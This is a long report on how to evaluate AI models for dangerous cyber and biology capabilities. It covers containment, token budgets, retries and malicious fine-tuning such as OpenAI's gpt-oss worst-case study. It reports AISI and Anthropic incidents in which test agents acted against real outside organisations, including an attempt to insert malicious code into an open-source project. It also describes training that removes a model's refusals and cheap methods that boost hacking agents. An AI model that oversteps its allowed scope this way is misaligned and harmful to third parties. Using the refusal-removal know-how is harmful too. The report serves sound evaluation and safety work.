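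Official guidance has nonetheless moved closer to METR's approach. In its 2026 guide, the International Network tells evaluators to read failed transcripts and sort the causes systematically. When there are too many to read, it tells them to use automated scanners, after checking the scanners against human judgements. AISI has released two tools for this kind of work, Inspect Scout and Transect. But the Network neither tests nor adopts METR's three types, and its guide sets aside much of what is specific to agents, where sorting the causes is most useful.

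A direct test would not be hard to design. Several teams could separately label the same failed runs, and another team could then spend a month trying to fix the failures. If METR is right, that team would fix nearly all the failures labelled spurious, but many of those labelled real would remain. Until someone runs this test, the categories are best used to show an evaluator's choices, and there is little basis for treating the adjusted score as a precise estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

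### Internet access and containment

The hardest decision about tools is whether to give the model internet access. A real hacker can download software and look up known flaws, so a test without internet access may understate what the model could do for him. But a model with access can also reach computers and people outside the test, and the evaluator has already removed the refusals and filters that might have restrained it.

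AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking challenge that AISI ran 122 times in July, using seven models on simulated networks. AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would, and it had the developers' classifiers turned off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that several cases had come close to causing it.

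Nine of the 10 runs came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, about 21% of its 43 attempts. The other came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made 35 attempts. These rates come from one challenge under unusual conditions, so they are weak evidence of how the models behave elsewhere.

Faults in the setup contributed to the agents' behaviour. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. Under METR's scheme, this is a bug in the task, which evaluators would look for because it lowers the score. Here it may also have made the agents more dangerous. The mistake does not fully explain their behaviour, because some agents acted the same way with correct instructions. AISI had also not told the agents to leave outside people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training did not need that instruction.

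AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October it announced, in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), that it could now resume most of its evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, begun to monitor evaluations in real time so that it could flag or block actions, and reviewed the design of its tests and environments. In the incident report it had promised extra checks that each task could be solved by the intended route, and said that staff would have to justify internet access each time. Open internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that it no longer is.

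Evaluators who decide to keep a model offline also have to make sure that it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an evaluation partner had connected them to the internet by mistake. According to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks, then resumed them with a classifier that ends a run and alerts a person if the model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets online.

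After its own investigation, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. That is hard to dispute after these incidents, but the safeguards can make a model look less capable than it is. If network controls block a tool that any attacker could download, the agent may fail a task that the attacker would complete. METR counts accidental over-restriction as a spurious failure. Deliberate restriction affects the score in the same way, so the evaluator should not treat the result as a limit of the model. Monitoring can also lower the score, since a run that the monitor ends might have succeeded by legitimate means a few steps later.

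Tighter limits can also make a score more accurate. Some models search online for the answers to test questions, so the International Network recommends turning off internet access where it is not essential. If the score then falls, the agents may have lost useful tools, the ability to cheat, or both.

Evaluators can recover some of the lost realism by supplying local copies of common tools and documentation, or by allowing connections only to a short list of approved sites. They can also report blocked runs separately. If the controls stopped 10 of 100 runs and the agent succeeded in 55 of the other 90, its score without the controls would be between 55% and 65%, assuming they did not affect those 90 runs. The evaluator could not then say that the model is below a threshold of 60%.

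## Deciding how much computation the model may spend

A well-prepared model can still fail because the test stops it too soon. An agent can usually keep working on an unsolved task for as long as someone pays for the computation, so evaluators have to set a limit. Until recently, the exact limit mattered little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 report on work with the security company Irregular, explains that older models soon lost track of long tasks, so a larger budget mostly added cost. On hacking tasks, AISI and Irregular found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget.

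### What the budget pays for

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. A token budget is the number of tokens a model may read and write in one attempt before the test stops it. Some tests limit steps, time or money instead.

Agents use many tokens because they reread the record of their work at every step. An agent that takes 100 steps with a record of 100,000 tokens reads 10 million tokens, even if it writes only a few pages. The service running the model has already processed most of this text, and companies usually charge much less for processing it again. A budget of 50 million tokens therefore costs far less than 50 million tokens of new writing.

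Context compaction keeps a long attempt within the context length by having the model summarise the older part of its record. The summary may leave out a detail that the agent needs later, such as a password it found in the first hour.

Evaluators can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or on many short ones. In a long attempt, the agent can build on what it has learned and fix its mistakes. Many short attempts let it start over, which helps if it tends to get stuck on a bad idea.

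Evaluators also decide what happens when the agent submits an answer. They can end the attempt, let the agent submit again without comment, or tell it whether the answer was right. An agent told that its answer was wrong has reason to keep looking. Without feedback, it may settle on a wrong answer or abandon a right one.

### Why a rising curve gives only a lower bound

If evaluators record how many tokens each success took, they can plot the score against the token budget, which gives the capability curve. The budget axis is normally logarithmic. METR (2026) describes the curve more generally, as the score as a function of the money, time or tokens used.

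Let *s*(*b*) be the share of attempts that succeed within *b* tokens. An attempt that succeeds within 10 million tokens has also succeeded within 50 million, so *s*(*b*) never falls as *b* grows. The score at a 10-million-token cap is therefore a lower bound on the same setup's score at any higher cap. If the curve is still rising at the cap, an attacker who can pay for more tokens will probably succeed more often than the model did in the test. A level curve is more reassuring, but it shows only that extra tokens have stopped helping in this setup, and they might help again with a better scaffold.

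On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds a little over 5 percentage points. The next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt. If a developer's threshold were 25%, a test at 2 million tokens would miss that the model could exceed it.

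### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, presents capability curves for 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers tested six of them, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For two hacking benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI results, which covered ten models on one and five on the other.

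Each model made five attempts at every task. On the five main benchmarks, it made five attempts with feedback and another five in which it was told only that its answer had arrived. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if three in a row were equivalent. Whenever its record passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised it. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used a simple scaffold to measure what plain, repeatable methods could achieve.

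| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain from usual budget to cap | Models still improving at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Work at a command line | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Repair and extend real software | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Some |
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mostly the newer ones |
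| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Some, and more of them with feedback |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | None |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 self-contained hacking exercises | – | 50 million | – | All ten |
| The Last Ones | One 32-step attack on a simulated company network | – | 100 million | – | Three of five |

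When the usual budget was a range, the researchers measured the gain from the top of that range. The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without.

HealthBench was the clear exception. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and raising the budget to more than 600 times that amount added almost nothing. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 summary of this and related work, suggests that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model giving medical advice has no such check. McFadyen and colleagues also allow that the models may have lacked the knowledge, or that the grading or the scaffold may have hidden an improvement.

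The paper's abstract lists TerminalBench among the benchmarks where larger budgets helped substantially, but the gain reported in the results is only 1.3 points. This is largely because the researchers started from a high budget. TerminalBench limits each task by time, with a median of 15 minutes and a maximum of 3.3 hours. The researchers converted the maximum into 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from there to 10 million, which is less than half a doubling. AISI instead starts from 1 million tokens and reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks by 10 million. Most people who run the standard test probably use a budget closer to 1 million tokens.

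The last column of the table also depends on a lenient rule. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as level if, over the last doubling of the budget, it was rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase, or about 0.3 points for the doubling itself. A model made 355 attempts at the capture-the-flag tasks, so two successes during that doubling were enough to count it as still improving. The column shows that some room for improvement remained, but the amount could be small.

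Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved tasks that earlier models could not, and they solved the tasks within their reach more reliably. Their reductions in token use were less consistent. A small budget can hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one, because part of the new model's advantage is on hard tasks that neither can finish within that budget.

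### How longer hacking tasks run out of budget

AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only at budgets of 10 million tokens or more. If the same share applies to the 71 tasks in the table, about six of them need budgets that large. Those six matter more than their number suggests, because tasks that need large budgets tend to be the hard ones.

The effect is larger in AISI's time horizons. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it has an 80% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon at the frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The fitted trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a horizon that doubled every four months at the smaller budget would double every two and a half months at the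 larger one.

The 14-hour figure is rough. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the longest task in the suite at 12 hours in May 2026, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI had added longer tasks by July, the estimate is longer than any task it tested.

AISI keeps the 2.5-million cap for tracking progress so that it can compare old and new models. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. A small budget makes sense for that purpose, but a developer who wants to argue that a model cannot carry out an attack needs a different test.

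Long tasks run out of budget first because they need more tokens. AISI compared human working time with the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to succeed, using 78 of its own tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. The relationship was roughly a power law:

tokens needed = *k* × (hours of human work)^*a*

AISI's estimates of the exponent *a* ranged from about 0.7 to 1. Suppose a one-hour task needs 2 million tokens, so that *k* is 2 million. A 20-hour task would then need 2 × 20^0.7, or about 16 million tokens, at the lower exponent and 40 million at the higher. In either case, a model that could finish the task would fail it if the test capped usage at 10 million tokens. That cap would be enough for tasks of up to about 10 hours at the lower exponent and 5 hours at the higher.

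These figures are for the successful run that used the fewest tokens, so a typical run would need more. They are also averages over many models, and a strong new model can need far fewer. AISI reported in May that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed all six of its longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens. An evaluator can therefore use the power law to spot a cap that is probably too low, but not to show that a cap is high enough.

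Cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent must link many steps into one attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two such ranges. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau. On The Last Ones, one of the two ranges, a gain of that size would take a model from 10 steps to about 16. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill to get this gain.

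The best single run in that study completed 22 of the 32 steps. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 3 of 10. AISI now estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert roughly 20 hours, and no model it tested could finish with a budget below 30 million tokens. That minimum falls within the range of 16 to 40 million in the worked example. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have seen partial progress and no completed attacks.

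McFadyen and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview did level off on this range, probably because Sonnet 4.5 had reached the limit of its ability and Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found plateaus for models from every release period it examined, though newer models could use more tokens before reaching theirs. A token cap that was high enough for last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

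### One long attempt or many short ones

Twenty independent attempts raise a 5% chance of success to about 64%, but only if the model has a 5% chance on that particular task. If a model scores 5% on a set of 100 tasks because it always solves the same five and never solves the rest, 20 attempts at each task would leave the score at 5%. In AISI's earlier example, a model scored 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is also enough for 25 short attempts. If each had an independent 5% chance on every task, the short attempts would solve about 72% of the tasks, compared with 30% for the long attempt. If the same few tasks accounted for all the successes, the short attempts would still solve only 5%. Evaluators need the results for each task to tell these cases apart.

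McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, and counted a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Splitting the budget this way raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, by 6 points on TerminalBench, and by only 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On the last three benchmarks, splitting helped only when the total budget was close to the cap, because shorter attempts ended before the agent had made enough progress. Newer models benefited less from splitting, and three of them did better on FrontierMath with one long attempt.

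Allowing ten attempts raised scores most on HealthBench, from 50% to 78%, although longer attempts had hardly helped there. This result is less certain because a language model graded the answers and its scores were noisy. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because the grader was too generous about as often as it was too harsh. However, the errors may not cancel out fully, because accepting any success among ten attempts gives the grader ten chances to be too generous.

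Many short attempts are often a poor substitute for one long attempt, and work on individual tasks helps explain why. Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between runs. The smooth curve of a benchmark's score against token budget is therefore the sum of many steeper curves, one for each task, that rise at different budgets. If a task takes a model about 20 million tokens, ten attempts of 5 million will almost certainly fail, while one attempt of 50 million has a good chance of succeeding.

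Very long attempts have their own problem. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents 100 million tokens for each of 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into a small space. The agents could keep improving their solutions, and the researchers compared their progress with what fresh attempts would have gained.

If one person makes *n* independent attempts at a task and another makes *m*, each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). On the Elo scale, which chess players use to turn win rates into ratings, that is a lead of 400 × log₁₀(*n*/*m*) points. Ten times as many attempts therefore give a 400-point lead on any task whose scores are continuous enough to avoid ties.

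Early on, the agents often gained more from continuing a session than they would have from starting a new one, but this eventually reversed for all of them. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens into three sessions. This beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355, equivalent to winning about 82% and 89% of the time. This is only one problem, and finding a better packing is very different from breaking into a network. Still, an evaluator who has tried only one long session and many short ones may have missed the best way to divide the budget.

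### How many runs to pay for

A large budget per attempt leaves less money for repeats, and a few failures are only weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If the model's true success rate is *p*, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten failures out of ten therefore allow a true rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence. With five failures out of five, the upper limit is 45%. The evaluator would need 59 runs without a success to lower it to 5%.

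A model that succeeds at a task in 5% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all ten of an evaluator's runs. An attacker who then makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Even with a correct setup, ten runs are too few to support the claim that the model can't do the task. Results from similar tasks can help, but only if the model's chance of success is similar across the tasks.

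Evaluators can run some tasks more times than others. AISI has released a tool called optstop, which keeps running tests where the result is uncertain and stops where the estimate is stable or precise enough. This would save money on tasks that a model nearly always solves and leave more for those with uncertain results.

Short runs can also answer some questions. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart by fitting a statistical model to 20 runs capped at 1 million tokens. The full evaluation used five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per run. But new models solved new tasks that were hard to predict from the short runs. A developer could reasonably use short runs to decide which models need a full test, but using them to rule out a dangerous capability would be risky because a model might succeed at a dangerous task they didn't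 predict.

### What an attacker could afford

A misuse test should give the model at least as much computation as the relevant attacker could afford. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI put the average cost of a run at around $10 and the highest at under $60. Most of Irregular's runs cost from under $1 to about $20, though a few approached $100. Evaluators pay much more in total because they need many tasks and repeats. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 107 tasks would cost about $5,350 per model, excluding staff and equipment. An attacker needs only the runs aimed at his target, and even $1,000 would pay for about 100 of them at that price.

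Estimates of these costs can be far too high. After AISI tested Mythos Preview with 100 million tokens per attempt, the writer Drew Breunig put the cost of each attempt at $12,500. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, points out that this is a ceiling because it prices every token at the rate for new output. He quotes AISI's figure of roughly $85 for a run of that size with a version of Anthropic's Opus 4. The models and prices differ, but a test designer who believed the $12,500 figure might have assumed that only states could afford such runs.

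Irregular suggests using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI recommends the budget where the cost per success is lowest as a way to measure capability without overspending.

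The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good guess at what a thrifty criminal would choose. It is less suitable for showing what a determined attacker could achieve, because someone set on breaking into one particular network will pay more. The method also doesn't work for tasks the model has never solved, because there are no successes to divide the cost by. For those tasks, the evaluator has to choose a budget based on the attacker's resources and how long the work is likely to take.

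Prices per token are falling, so a budget that only a rich attacker can afford at the time of the test may later be affordable to a poorer one. Open-weight models contribute to this fall. The Decoder reported that, in AISI's tests, open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking performance of closed models from four to seven months earlier and were much cheaper to run. An evaluator who tests only up to budgets that are affordable today will have to repeat the work when prices fall, and testing with larger budgets now avoids some of that.

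Defenders can also spend tokens to find flaws. Willison (2026) discusses Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding flaws for as long as somebody pays, a system's owner has to spend more on finding them than attackers will. If owners do this, the flaws that take the fewest tokens to find will disappear first, and attackers will need larger budgets to find the rest. This is another reason to test models with budgets well beyond what is enough today.

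### Whether the attacker gets the same feedback

In AISI's hacking tests, the model received feedback on whether it had completed the task. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where an outside check already exists, such as running code. Hackers usually have such a check, because they can practice on their own copy of the software and fail as often as they like without anyone noticing.

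AISI's cyber ranges were undefended, and the agent started with access to the network. On a real company's live network, a failed attempt might alert someone who then closes the way in, so the next attempt would not be independent of the last. The RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that tests probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. Such tests are much more expensive, and their results depend on the defenders' skill. Until they are common, it seems fair to assume that an attacker can retry freely when looking for flaws in software, but to be more doubtful of this when the target is a defended network.

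Feedback is much scarcer in biology, and taking a majority vote among the model's own answers may not make up for the shortage. OpenAI found that majority voting did not raise the biology scores of its open-weight model gpt-oss.

Leaving feedback out of a test does not fully solve this problem. In their runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave credit if any of the submitted answers was correct, so the score applies only if somebody could pick out the correct one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. HealthBench fell the most, because models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. HealthBench is about medicine, but a novice asking for dangerous biological advice would have similar trouble telling which answer was best. An evaluator could report one score based on the best answer, for experts who can recognise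 it, and another based on the last answer, for novices who can't.

### The low end of the curve

The right-hand end of a capability curve shows what a well-funded group might achieve. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the left-hand end also matters, because it shows what people with little money can do. Suppose two models both solve 40% of a set of hacking tasks with 50 million tokens, but with 1 million tokens, the first solves 30% and the second 5%. If evaluators reported only the score at 50 million, the models would seem equally dangerous, though the first would be far more useful to an amateur with a small budget.

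Newer models also tended to start solving tasks at lower compute budgets on all six benchmarks where the researchers compared generations. The trend was moderate and rests on six to ten models per benchmark, but it suggests that soon after models become able to give dangerous help, they may need little computation to do so.

An attacker can also choose a weaker model and use more computation to run it. MIRI estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times (10^1.4) as much computation when it runs to reach the same score. Extra running computation helps less on hard, long tasks, where larger models get more from each token. An attacker with a small open-weight model may therefore be able to make up the difference on a short exploit but not on a 20-hour attack.

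Reporting the whole curve serves both purposes, and it takes little extra work after the long runs because the records already show when each success came. Many published results don't give even the cap. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources, including company reports and leaderboards, and found that 42 did not state a token budget.

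## Training the model for the dangerous task

Better prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets do not change the model's weights. An attacker who can change the weights can also train the model for his task, so a test without any training may underestimate what he could achieve. Fine-tuning is usually the most expensive way to elicit a capability, so evaluators need to know when it is necessary.

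### When a test should include training

The clearest case is a model whose weights the developer plans to publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, malicious actors can fine-tune an open-weight model to perform better at harmful tasks or to undo its safety training. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore calls worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote the framework for Concordia AI, which works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models.

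A developer that keeps its weights private needs the same kind of test if the attackers it plans for include someone who could steal them. If the developer sells a fine-tuning service, the evaluator should train the model through that service, with its filters and limits in place, because customers would face them too. Training is also worth trying when a model's results suggest it is hiding an ability. If none of these conditions applies, testing a specially trained model may overstate the risk.

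### Removing refusals and adding skill

An attacker might train a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. This anti-refusal training adds no knowledge, but it can greatly raise the model's test score if the model had been refusing the questions. An attacker might also use domain training, in which the model practices the dangerous task or harmless tasks that need the same skills. A laboratory that trains a model to help its own biologists might unintentionally make it more useful to an attacker.

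Both kinds of training can use either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers, which someone has to supply. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This doesn't require example answers, but it does require a reliable way to score attempts. Reliable scoring is easier to find in hacking than in biology, where experts usually have to write the questions and decide what counts as a good answer.

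With enough training, an evaluator may give the model a new capability instead of bringing out one it already had. This matters little for estimating the potential for misuse if an attacker could do the same training.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the researchers tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning.

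Their simulated attacker understands machine learning, has good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. The attacker could train the finished gpt-oss model considerably further, but could not build one as good from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few real attackers could match.

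The researchers first trained the model not to refuse by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed about the same. For the biology part of the study, they also trained the model to use a web browser while it worked and gave it specialist biology material. They added practice in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols because the model was furthest behind human experts at that task.

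The researchers compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" threshold, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The biology version of gpt-oss did as follows on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | What it covers | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Above an approximate expert score of 20% | Lower | About equal to all three |
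| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in print | Below the experts' consensus score of 80% | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | Below the median expert score of 42% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in protocols that experts wrote from their own laboratory work | Below a strong expert score of 36.4% | Lower | Clearly above all three |

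The one-point lead over o3 is too small to mean much, and OpenAI's gpt-oss model card still lists o3 as the best performer on that test. On four other tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, the trained model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

For the cybersecurity part of the study, the researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges and tested it on unseen, harder challenges at a professional level. Its score rose slightly, but the gain could have been due to chance, and the score stayed three points below o3's. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, and none of them completed an attack unaided.

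OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such results, concluded that even the trained versions did not reach the High threshold in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that was already public but would not substantially advance it.

### What the training added

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused every question.

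Neither change helped much with hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks. After training, it didn't try the browser in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools and dropping promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that training on hacking did little to fix these weaknesses, because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent.

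However, METR's guidelines would treat some of these habits as spurious failures. Wallace and colleagues tried a scaffold in which the model proposed several next steps and chose the best. They also tried supervised training on a stronger model's successful runs. Neither added more than four percentage points. They acknowledge that their scaffolds were simple and that one that delegates parts of the task to other agents might do better. The cyber result is therefore good evidence that more practice of the same kind would not help, but weaker evidence about what a skilled engineer could get from the model.

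Retrying might help an attacker more. The researchers fitted this curve to the results on the professional challenges:

share solved within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. *α* would be 1 if attempts were independent, and it is lower when the model tends to fail in the same way each time. The curve implies that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. Wallace and colleagues think this many attempts could be feasible for a well-resourced attacker working on a private copy of the software, but would probably deter one who must stay unnoticed on a live system.

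They also tested majority voting in biology. In this method, several copies of the model answer a multiple-choice question independently, and the most common answer becomes the final answer. Adding more copies did not raise the score on the Tacit Knowledge test.

Voting can leave the overall score unchanged because it helps on questions the model usually gets right and hurts on those it usually gets wrong. Suppose each question has two plausible answers. If the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a vote among three copies is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 35% of the time. Voting also makes no difference if the model gives the same answer every time. The null result covers only one way of using computation on one multiple-choice test.

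### Large improvements for less than $36

OpenAI barely improved hacking performance with an expensive training method. In the same year, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, reported a large gain from less than $36 of computing. They gave a hypothetical attacker eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI processor. The attacker could use only the model itself and feedback from the tasks, with no help from a stronger model or human expert.

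They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model, on 36 exercises from InterCode CTF, which are taken from a hacking competition for high school students. The plain agent solved 58% in a single attempt. Within the budget, the best method improved this score by more than 40%, to at least 81% if the gain is relative to the baseline.

Little of this improvement came from training. In the most effective method, the agent rewrote its own prompt after each failure and tried again. Wei and colleagues also tried self-training, in which the model attempts practice tasks and then learns from its own successes. Training on just 33 successful runs improved the model's performance on tasks outside the practice set. But collecting practice runs and testing different versions takes computation, so self-training was inefficient when computation was limited.

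Training the model further, for ten passes through the 33 runs, improved its single-attempt results on the practice tasks, but its attempts became more alike and it gained less from retrying. The best version therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. He may get only one attempt at a login page that locks an account after several failures, so Wei and colleagues expect him to improve the agent beforehand.

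The studies' different starting points help reconcile their results. Wei and colleagues started with a single attempt by a weaker model in a basic setup. OpenAI started with a model that had already had extensive agent training and counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded, so it had some of the easy gains before the extra training began. The $36 result also comes from only 36 easy exercises, and part of the gain comes from allowing several attempts instead of one. It is good evidence that a static, single-attempt test can badly understate a hacking agent's abilities, but it does not show that spending $36 would improve a recent model by a similar amount on a hard target.

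### How far the gpt-oss conclusion holds

OpenAI trained gpt-oss for the dangerous task and compared it with rival open-weight models that it had not trained this way. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison understates what an attacker could get from the rivals, but say they could not afford to repeat the training on every model. They add that most differences in the setup favoured gpt-oss, so a rival that still scored higher was probably more capable.

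This weakness is less dangerous than underestimating gpt-oss, because it leads OpenAI to overestimate the added risk. The release adds risk only to the extent that an attacker could score higher with gpt-oss than with any other open-weight model. Suppose OpenAI measured 60% for gpt-oss and 57% for the best rival, a difference of 3 points. If training would have raised the rival to 62%, the release adds nothing. But if a better team could also have raised gpt-oss to 70%, the release adds 8 points even against the trained rival, and OpenAI underestimated the risk.

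So the conclusion depends mainly on how close OpenAI came to the best possible version of gpt-oss. Simulated tampering probably gives a better estimate of what attackers could extract than ordinary testing does. Tse and colleagues argue that it also gives a tighter upper bound, but it isn't strictly an upper bound, because another team might train the model better. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no real, previously unknown flaws. An attacker might also restore the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training.

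OpenAI's o4-mini had roughly twice as much biology-related training data as gpt-oss but did about equally well on biology tests once neither model refused. Wallace and colleagues take this as a hint that restoring the data filtered out of gpt-oss would bring no quick gains. However, *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) finds that in models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences, fine-tuning may recover harmful capabilities that developers tried to prevent by filtering. Even without fine-tuning, a simple statistical model could extract useful predictions about virulence from the internal values of one such model, Evo 2. These models differ a good deal from language models, so the findings don't show what would happen if the data were restored to gpt-oss, but they are a reason to test it.

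Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of the biology tests were also proxy tasks, measuring steps that are likely to hold an attacker back. A model that can't find the mistake in a protocol would probably be a poor guide in a laboratory, but one that can find it might still fail to get a novice through months of practical work. The hacking tests have a similar limit. Wallace and colleagues treat poor results as a strong sign that a model lacks skills it would need for an attack, but do not claim that good results would prove the opposite.

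An outside review by METR (2025) notes that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. The claim that gpt-oss was below the High threshold because it was no better than o3 therefore depended heavily on how well the models handled protocol errors. After advice from METR and other reviewers, OpenAI added training material on this skill and a new test of it, TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also scored below the experts.

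METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR's main remaining concern was the threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal score thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can see that the trained model scored below o3 on most tests, but they can't tell how far either model was from the High threshold.

The claim about added risk also depends on what other developers have already published. When OpenAI began testing, its main comparison was DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the tests and made gpt-oss look like a smaller advance over existing models, although gpt-oss itself had not changed.

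Small gains can still add up over many releases. If each of ten successive releases scores 3 points above the best model already public, none looks like a large advance, but together they raise the best public score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the accumulated gains call for a different threshold.

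### Open-weight releases in 2026

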